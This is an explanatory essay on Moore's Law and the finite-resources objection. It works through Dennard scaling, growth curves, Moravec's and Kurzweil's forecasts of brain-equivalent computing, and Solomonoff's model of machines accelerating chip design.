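# Moore's Law as an argument for endless exponential growth in computing, and the objection from finite resources

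## What Moore's Law says and how exponential growth works

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip, counted at the size where each component costs least, doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published it in 1965 with an interval of one year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two. Since the 1990s, forecasters have extrapolated the trend to predict when computers will match and then surpass the human brain. Critics raise the finite-resources objection, that nothing can double forever when matter, energy, money and talent are finite. Hardly anyone on either side thinks the growth will be endless, so they mostly disagree about whether it will last long enough for computers to surpass the brain.

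Reduced to its premises, the forecasters' argument runs as follows:

1. Computing power doubles at regular intervals.
2. It will go on doubling at something like the same pace.
3. Enough computing power yields AI at the human level and then superhuman AI, meaning AI that exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

If all three premises hold, superhuman AI will arrive, and the trend gives a rough date. The finite-resources objection is directed at premise 2. Premise 3 is more about intelligence than chips, so a person can accept steady doubling and still reject it. Premise 1 refers to "computing power", which is not what Moore counted, so it is less plainly factual than it looks.

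### The predictions of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor when the magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of the components business. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that holds many transistors, resistors and other parts. At the time, chips cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and their main buyer was the military. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that chips would become the cheaper way to make electronics.

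The argument rests on how the cost per component changes as more components are put on a chip. A manufacturer pays about the same for a small piece of silicon and its package however many components it holds, so on simple chips the cost per component falls nearly in inverse proportion to the number of components. But each added component can fail, so the yield, which is the share of chips that work, drops, and the cost of the defective chips is spread over the working ones. Past a certain number of components, these losses outweigh the savings and the cost per component rises.

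In an invented example, a chip costs one dollar to make and each added component cuts the yield by 2 per cent. The cost per working component is then 1 / (N × 0.98^N) dollars for a chip with N components. This cost is 12 cents for 10 components, 5.5 cents for 50 and 28 cents for 200, with the minimum close to 50. If engineers halve the failure rate to 1 per cent, the minimum moves to about 100 components and the cost there drops to 2.7 cents. Better manufacturing therefore lowers the minimum cost per component and raises the number of components at which it occurs. Moore tracked this moving minimum.

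Gordon Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components, and he found that this number had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. He also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was possible. Manufacturers could already place components two-thousandths of an inch apart, and at that spacing 65,000 of them would fill about a quarter of a square inch.

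Ten doublings from 50 give only 51,200. Moore (2006) explained the shortfall in *Moore's Law at 40*, where he recalled that his 1965 data point was a laboratory device with approximately sixty components and that he had plotted the counts in powers of two. Ten doublings from 64 give 65,536. The prediction was based on few data points. The internal draft had five, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction. Moore saw no reason why the rate should not hold "for at least ten years", but he called the longer term more uncertain.

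Growth followed the line for those ten years, and Carver Mead of Caltech named the trend Moore's Law. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke the growth down by source. Since the first planar transistor of 1959, the component count had risen about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Together they make 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components.

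The newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, packed their parts so tightly that Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Cleverness had accounted for nearly seven of the sixteen doublings. Larger chips and finer lines had accounted for the other nine or so, which over sixteen years is one doubling every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to two years and expected growth to slow to that rate "by the end of the decade". But the rate changed at once, because stray radiation from the packaging wiped data from charge-coupled memories and Intel gave up on them.

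The 18-month doubling period that many people quote as Moore's Law came from Dave House, an Intel colleague of Moore's. According to Moore (2003), House reasoned that if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years while the transistors also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. Moore said that he himself had given periods of one year and two years, but never 18 months. On his own plot of Intel processors since 1971, performance had doubled about every 20 months. Over twenty years, an 18-month doubling multiplies a quantity by about 10,000, while a two-year doubling multiplies it by about 1,000. The error also appears in writing about AI. *Has Moore's Law actually slowed down?*, a forum post, quotes an OpenAI article that gives Moore's Law "an 18 month doubling period".

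No law of physics fixes the interval at any of these values. Moore said that chip makers noticed a new generation of manufacturing technology arriving every three years, and that some began aiming for two to get ahead of their competitors. The pace then quickened. The trend has thus been partly a schedule that the industry set for itself and spent money to meet, so it is less safe to extrapolate than a physical regularity such as a planet's orbit.

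### Five quantities under one name

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Moore's Law was dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said that it was alive and well. People use the term for at least five different quantities. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* presents both remarks and suggests that loose use of the term may explain the disagreement.

| Quantity | What it measures | What can raise it |
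|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon | Tighter packing or larger chips |
| Density | Components per unit of area | Finer lines, less wasted space |
| Processor speed | Operations that one processor completes per second | A faster clock, more work per tick, more processing cores |
| Price-performance | Speed per unit of money, adjusted for inflation | Faster chips, cheaper manufacture, thinner profit margins |
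| Total computing | All the computing available or used | Better chips, or simply more of them |

Strictly, Moore's Law covers only the number of components on a chip, and Moore meant the number that gives the lowest cost per component, not the largest number that anyone can build. Processor makers kept close to his 1975 rate for half a century. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows a rise from 2,308 transistors on a processor in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. But Jonathan Koomey, who studies the efficiency of computing, has compiled processor data through 2025 with colleagues at MIT, and he concludes in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) that the law is "definitely slowing".

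The number of transistors on a chip can grow without an increase in density if the chip gets larger. According to The Chip Letter, the main chip in Intel's 8080 processor of the 1970s covered 20 square millimetres and Apple's M1 Max covers 425, so the larger area alone accounts for about a 20-fold increase in the count. In an extreme case, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer had 1.2 trillion transistors, far above the trend in components per chip, because it used far more silicon.

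Clock rate, for decades the main source of processor speed, stalled in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept rising. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the practical ceiling at around 4 gigahertz, or four billion ticks per second. Designers used the extra transistors to add cores, which help only with work that a program can divide among them.

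Price-performance and total computing came apart just as sharply in the recent AI boom. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the performance a dollar bought in AI chips improved by only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. Over those same six quarters, by its figures, quarterly spending on the chips rose from about $3.8 billion to about $27 billion in constant dollars, a factor of seven. The computing capacity that buyers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI found, and nearly all of that growth came from money. Then a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market and price-performance began to double yearly. The average from 2023 to 2025 works out at 49 per cent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, so anyone who had judged the trend from its first six quarters would have got it badly wrong. (These figures use the peak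 speeds on the chips' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach.)

The computing capacity added in a period and the total capacity in existence can grow at different rates. Quarterly additions of AI computing have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the installed stock tripled during 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

For an argument about machine intelligence, the component count is the least useful of the five. A program needs operations per second, and its owner has to pay for them, so forecasters have applied the law to speed and price instead. *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024), a blog post that follows the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, reasons that customers buy computing speed and storage, not transistors, and so plots speed back through machines that had no chips. Speed is a reasonable measure for this purpose,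 but Moore's cost curve only explains why the count on a chip should rise. It does not explain a trend among relays and vacuum tubes, so the longer trend needs its own justification.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

For about thirty years, the distinction between component count and speed hardly mattered, because speed rose with component count. The reason is Dennard scaling, a set of rules that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out for the MOSFET, the standard transistor of digital chips. A MOSFET is a switch in which voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others.

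Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, shrink the device by a factor κ (kappa). They divide every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. They divide the voltage by κ as well, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The rest follows in steps:

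1. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the charges in it move at the same velocity over a shorter path.
2. The current falls by κ. So does the capacitance, which is the amount of charge the circuit must move per volt each time it switches.
3. The switching delay is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current. Each of the three falls by κ, so the delay falls by κ too and the circuit runs κ times faster.
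4. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses κ² times less of it.
5. Each circuit also takes up κ² times less area. Power per unit of area is therefore unchanged.

The scaling factor κ was usually 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). Each generation therefore fit about twice as many transistors (1.4² ≈ 2) in the same area and ran them 1.4 times faster for the same total power. Designers could use the extra transistors to do about 1.4 times as much work per clock cycle. Combined with the faster clock, this meant that doubling the number of components about doubled performance, as Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* explains.

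Dennard and his colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at two scales, with κ = 5. When they rescaled the smaller device's voltages and currents by five and plotted the results, its behaviour closely matched that of the larger one. They also reported that the small current that leaks through a transistor below its switching voltage does not scale down in the same way. This leakage later helped end Dennard scaling, around 2006.

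Moore had roughly anticipated this in 1965, nine years before Dennard's paper. He asked whether tens of thousands of components would overheat a chip, and answered that a flat structure has a cooling surface close to every source of heat. He added that most of the power goes into driving lines and capacitances, which stay small when the circuit is small. He wrote that shrinking the parts lets a designer "operate the structure at higher speed for the same power per unit area".

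Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, the number of components could not have kept growing for decades, because the heat would eventually have melted the chips. That is right for chips whose clocks keep getting faster, but the number still rose after 2006 because designers stopped raising the clock rate.

### Exponential, S-curve and hyperbolic growth

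A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its size after t years is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T).

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis is marked in powers of two or ten, which is why Moore's plots look orderly. Each doubling also adds slightly more than all the earlier doublings combined. For a time in the 1970s, the number of transistors ever made more than doubled each year, so the industry built more electronics in a year than had existed when the year began.

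An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)).

While x is far below K, the curve nearly matches an exponential with doubling time T. The relative growth rate falls in proportion to the gap between x and K, so it is half its starting value when x reaches half of K and close to zero when x is near K.

Hyperbolic growth goes the other way. Its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and its formula is

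x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/t*),

where t* is a finite date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half of the time still left before t*, so every doubling is twice as quick as the one before.

In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and take two years to double for the first time. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola reaches infinity at year 4.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
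|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | infinite |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | – |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | – |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | – |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | – |

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before t*, and the useful question is how far it gets first. The S-curve is a harder problem for forecasters because after ten years and five doublings it is only 3 per cent below the exponential, which is less than the scatter in most data on chips. A record of steady doubling therefore supports premise 1 but gives little support to premise 2, and evidence about a ceiling has to come from something other than the curve.

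Moore said in 2003 that no physical quantity can change exponentially forever, and his own work provides an example. In 1975 he remarked that the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips had been growing about as fast as the chips, and could be expected to keep growing. If that trend had continued until 2000, wafers would have been 57 inches across. When Moore told the story in 2006, the industry was using wafers about 12 inches (300 millimetres) across.

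## The case for human-level machines from ever cheaper computing

Forecasters need four numbers to turn this argument into a date: the amount of computing that can do the work of a human brain, the amount a dollar buys today, how fast that amount grows, and the price somebody will pay for the machine. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil each gave all four around the turn of the century. Both tracked computing power per dollar rather than component counts, and both expected a home computer to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

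### Moravec's estimate of the brain

In the 1970s, Moravec worked on robot vision at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its founder, John McCarthy, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent, but Moravec's own programs convinced him that the computers were also too slow. Moravec (1998) recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that each image from a robot's camera contained a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds just to access every point and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more than that every tenth of a second.

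Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates the gap using the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job, so comparing the two gives a rough conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing power. Computing power here is measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

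1. The nerve that leads from the retina to the brain has about a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Ten million detections therefore take a billion instructions, and a computer needs 1,000 MIPS to keep up with a retina.
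4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The 100,000 is a round figure. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the ratio of brain to retina could be as low as 30,000. A larger assumption is that one kind of nerve tissue is representative of all the others. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls this "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

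The estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, much as a vision program finds edges without simulating any cell in the eye.

In one of the comments the journal published alongside the article, the researcher Anders Sandberg objected that the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain because it is highly optimised and very regular. By Sandberg's figures, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that the correction would raise the estimate, but a smaller ratio lowers it.) Sandberg also counted signals in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. With 10^14 links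 between groups of neurons, 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the cortex alone would need 10 billion MIPS. The two methods give results ranging from a hundredth of Moravec's figure to 100 times that figure.

Moravec replied that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice as large, so volume is a better guide than the number of neurons. He also thought that the number of signals is a poor measure of useful results, because the same amount of switching can accomplish very different amounts of work. He allowed that his own figure might be too high or too low. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely because it has to be thin and transparent, or may have found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where that constraint does not apply.

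Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain the near-even match. But the check adds little, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If matching the brain took 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of one in 3,000 would explain the match equally well.

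His comparison with memory is not much stronger. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stored one byte, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again suggests 100 million MIPS. Moravec himself pointed out that computers have this ratio because people want machines that respond at a human pace.

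### The $1,000 brain and the 2020s

By this estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998, at a few million MIPS, were within a factor of a hundred of the brain, and their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. Moravec did not expect anyone to use them for AI. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners needed them for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could run, while human beings were plentiful. He reasoned that there would be no commercial reason to build humanlike machines until they were cheaper than people, which he thought would happen when a machine's "brain" cost about $1,000.

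Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, finds Moravec's $1,000 threshold puzzlingly low. A $1,000 brain that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour. Grace estimates that a computer able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth around $1 million, and raising the budget to that level makes the forecast date a little over a decade earlier. Moravec's low threshold therefore makes his forecast later, and in that sense more cautious. Buyers in the recent AI boom have since paid much more than he assumed.

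To measure the rate of growth, Moravec compiled the speed and cost of about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and plotted MIPS per $1,000 in 1997 dollars. From 1900 to 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators achieved a thousandfold improvement over calculation by hand, or one doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980 the improvement was a millionfold, or one doubling every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s. Because the doubling time shrank, the points curve upward even on a graph marked in powers of ten.

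The last machine in the data, a Gateway personal computer of 1997, delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS would require an 840,000-fold increase, or nearly twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until 2017, at one every 18 months until about 2026, and at one every two years until 2036. Moravec forecast that machines with enough power for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. His forecast could therefore still hold if doubling slowed to the 18-month pace of the 1980s, but not if it slowed to the two-year pace of the decades before.

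Moravec gave later dates for the intelligence itself. In the preface to his 1998 book, he forecast humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, around 2038. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from December 1999, he expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The gap between the dates reflects a plan for four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human.

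### Why fifty years of computing had produced so little intelligence

Moravec estimated that the computers of the late 1990s had only about the power of an insect's nervous system. Many AI researchers thought it absurd to expect human-level machines within decades when the first fifty years had yielded so little. Moravec answered that the computers available to AI programs had not become faster for thirty of those years.

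Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reports that the computing power available to one AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets per machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. In the mid-1960s, with generous defence funding, AI researchers used supercomputers that cost $10 million. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Then machine prices could fall no further, and the power available to a program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those same years, programs became able to recognise speech and printed text, and experimental vehicles drove across whole countries mostly unaided.

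This is the best evidence in the case for premise 3, that enough computing yields intelligence, because it explains both the long stagnation and its end. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the commentators, noticed a weakness in it. Faster hardware had improved chess programs, vision and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processing speed. The researchers preferred problems where a program's success seemed to depend on how much knowledge it contained, and there was no evidence that faster computers would help with those problems.

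Hanson also asked whether, if speed was the constraint, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations, whose power doubles each year, would have enough computing for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He still thought computing set the pace under the conditions of 1998, but in his example human-level AI also requires human research effort, which does not double every year.

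### The engineers who had already predicted the end

Moravec knew that "knowledgeable people in the semiconductor industry" regularly gave detailed reasons why the growth would soon stop. He replied that their earlier predictions had been wrong.

In the mid-1970s the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, and experienced engineers argued in many articles that they could not shrink much further. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Each component contained so few impurity atoms that the engineers expected random variation to spoil most components soon. They also predicted that atoms would creep through the crystal, neighbouring wires would interfere with each other, and chips would give off more heat than anyone could remove. Radiation was already erasing small memory cells, the fault that had made Intel give up on charge-coupled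 memories.

Engineers solved all of these problems. They printed with light of shorter wavelengths, placed impurities more precisely, lowered voltages, and found better insulators, better heat sinks and non-radioactive packaging. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. Engineers in the industry had barely noticed them because they were busy perfecting existing processes, and companies invested heavily in the alternatives only when they needed them.

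In 1996 scientific magazines and national newspapers published a new round of warnings about computer chips. Features were nearing 0.1 micrometres, and at that size electrons would soon leak out of transistors by quantum tunnelling. Wires were crowding out components, heat was rising again, and a new factory cost close to a billion dollars. Moravec thought the cost of factories showed only how competitive the industry was, since smaller factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities at a higher price. In response to the physical problems, he pointed to devices that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons, such as single-electron transistors and quantum dots. These work better as they get smaller, and he expected them to operate at room temperature at about 0.01 micrometres, with more than a thousand times the density of existing chips.

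The history shows that people who know a process well can underestimate how far it will go. It is weaker support for the devices Moravec hoped for, because engineers overcame the difficulties of the 1970s by improving the ordinary silicon transistor, whereas his answer to the fears of 1996 relied partly on replacing it. However, he expected existing techniques to last another ten years and produce details smaller than 0.1 micrometres, and he did not think humanlike robots would have to wait for molecular or quantum computers.

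### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil agreed with the engineers that the transistor would stop shrinking. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicts that Moore's Law will end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor will be only a few atoms wide, and denies that this will end the growth of computing. His evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century, which plots the speed that $1,000 bought in constant dollars. The machines belong to five paradigms, or methods of building computers:

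- electromechanical calculators, such as those of the 1890 US census
- machines that computed with relays, which are electrically operated switches
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
- computers made from separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches
- computers made from integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's Law applies

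Growth continued through all four changes of method, and it sped up. Kurzweil estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil explains this growth with his law of accelerating returns. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. As it matures, further improvement gets harder and money moves into possible successors. One of them starts a new S-curve before the old one flattens. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank during the 1950s until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a strong niche market in portable radios. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips in the same way.

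The succession of S-curves would keep growth going, and Kurzweil describes two kinds of feedback that would make it exponential and then faster than exponential. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers speed up improvement. And as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, including on its further development. He answers the finite-resources objection by arguing that the resources behind this process are "relatively unbounded".

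For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2×10^16 calculations per second. His model then yields these dates:

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain (2×10^16 calculations per second) | 2023 | 2037 |
| Ten billion human brains (2×10^26) | 2049 | 2059 |

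### Checking the mathematics

The dates come from a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data. For a given year, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The term in the exponent grows from 6 to 20.4 over a century, so the formula gives 10^−5 for 1900 and 10^9.4 for 2000. The slope of the curve at any date gives the doubling time.

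| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 8 months |

The forecasts for $1,000 therefore follow from the curve, but they also depend on an assumption about what computers will calculate. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts the simple operations of neural networks, which he considers at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Without that difference in cost, his date for matching one human brain would be about six years later.

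Kurzweil also derives the shape of the curve from a small model. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the money that people spend on computing. The model has three assumptions:

1. Computing power per unit of money is proportional to knowledge, so V is proportional to W.
2. Spending grows exponentially, so N is proportional to e^(bt), where t is time and b is the growth rate of spending.
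3. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to all the computing that people buy, which is N times V.

Together they give dW/dt = a × e^(bt) × W, where a is a constant. With W₀ as the knowledge at the start, the solution is

W = W₀ × exp((a/b) × (e^(bt) − 1)).

This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. But the solution printed in the 2001 essay is not a double exponential, although Kurzweil calls it one. It has the form (C^(pt))^(qt), where C, p and q are constants. Multiplying the exponents gives C^(pqt²), so the exponent grows only with the square of time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets the problem up as a differential equation and reaches a true double exponential.

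Because of the slip, the 2001 derivation, as printed, does not explain the curve it accompanies. The dates are unaffected, because Kurzweil took them from the fitted curve, which is a true double exponential. The two kinds of curve would also be hard to tell apart in the data. A curve of the printed kind can pass through the fitted curve's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000, and it reaches the computing power of one human brain for $1,000 only about three years later. The table compares it with two kinds of steady doubling, all starting from 10^9.4 in 2000.

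| Growth after 2000 | One brain for $1,000 | Ten billion brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 2023 | 2049 |
| Exponent growing with the square of time | 2027 | 2060 |
| Steady doubling every 1.2 years | 2028 | 2068 |
| Steady doubling every two years | 2046 | 2112 |

If growth in computing kept its pace of 2000 without accelerating, the date for matching a single human brain would hardly change, but the date for matching all human brains would be nineteen years later.

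In Kurzweil's model the acceleration comes entirely from spending, N. If N stops growing, the equation reduces to dW/dt proportional to W, which gives ordinary exponential growth. His forecasts for the middle of the century therefore assume that spending on computing will keep multiplying for decades.

The curve's good fit is also weak evidence for the model, because different assumptions produce similar growth. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a short note on his website, Moravec assumes that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = exp(W). If people add knowledge at a constant rate without help from computers, computing power still grows exponentially. A century of steady doubling fits both this model and Kurzweil's first feedback, so we cannot infer from it whether better computers have been speeding up their own improvement.

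### Why both men thought the brain estimate mattered little

Moravec estimates that the brain performs 10^14 instructions per second, and Kurzweil estimates 2×10^16 calculations per second. If one treats the units as equivalent, the estimates differ by a factor of 200. That is fewer than eight doublings, so at one doubling a year it changes the forecast by less than eight years, though a difference that large would ruin a forecast in most fields.

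Kurzweil used the same reasoning against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that tiny structures inside neurons carry out quantum computations. Kurzweil calculated that if these structures made each neuron a thousand times more complex, computers would match the brain only about nine years later. Underestimating the brain's complexity by a factor of a million would delay the match by 17 years, and a factor of a billion would delay it by around 24. Each further factor of a thousand adds fewer years because he assumed that the doubling time shrinks. In the 2005 appendix, he halved his estimate for the brain to 10^16, but the forecast stayed at 2023.

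Moravec's forecasts show that rapid growth in computing can offset a large increase in the estimated requirement for human-level machines. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second, then his estimate for the brain, by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate tenfold and cut the price to $1,000. The new target required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but he still predicted a date of about 2030 because data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster than before.

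This tolerance for error shrinks when the doubling slows and disappears when it stops. A thousandfold error shifts the predicted date by ten years if computing per dollar doubles annually, but by 17 years at the 1.7-year doubling that Epoch AI measured for AI chips between 2023 and 2025. If growth ended at 10^15 calculations per second for $1,000, computers at that price would have passed Moravec's figure but would never reach Kurzweil's. The argument that errors in the estimate hardly matter therefore assumes premise 2 and cannot be used to defend it.

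The full range of estimates is also much wider than the gap between these two. Grace compares them with figures from Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for emulating a brain in detail, which run from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second depending on how much of the biology the program must reproduce. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, hardware equal to a human brain cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour. Even if computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years, that range spreads the possible dates over about half a century.

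### Hardware, software and 2045

Kurzweil called fast enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence and said that the software was critical too. He proposed to develop that software mainly by copying the brain's design. He expected the resolution of brain scanners to keep improving exponentially, and robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside by about 2030. He cited as an early success Lloyd Watts's working model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds.

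Kurzweil also used hardware to date what he calls the Singularity, a time of technological change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier history. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. He predicted that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, or 10^26 calculations per second in total, which is about the capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s $1,000 alone would buy that much, so one year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. He therefore set the date of the Singularity at 2045.

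These figures do not match his fitted curve, which reaches 10^17 in 2026 and only about 10^24.4 in 2045. AI Impacts also sees no clear reason for the break to come at a billion times human capacity, since machines equal to all human brains would already be built every year in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil forecast that software would be good enough by 2029 for a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. AI Impacts objects that he describes the understanding of the brain as growing exponentially but never compares this progress with progress in hardware or measures it in years. The trend in computing per dollar can be used to estimate when the hardware will be ready, but his date for the software depends on his expectation that brain research will keep pace.

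## The case that growth accelerates once machines design the chips

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when computers would match the brain, and in their forecasts human engineers design the chips until then. The speed explosion is an argument about what happens afterward. If machines as capable as those engineers take over the design work, each faster chip also speeds up the designers, so the next chip arrives sooner and growth becomes hyperbolic. The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the argument, traces it in *The Singularity* (2010) to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

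### Solomonoff's growing research community

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, models the number of researchers, not their speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, where the human community counts as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The model has two equations:

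dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Under the first equation, money adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, a community twice as large improves computing twice as fast. Solomonoff set the constant A at 0.173, so that people alone double x every four years, which was his estimate of the pace in 1985. Once machines have doubled the community, x doubles every two years. Together the equations give

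dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because c² outgrows c, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1). With a tenth of the money it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

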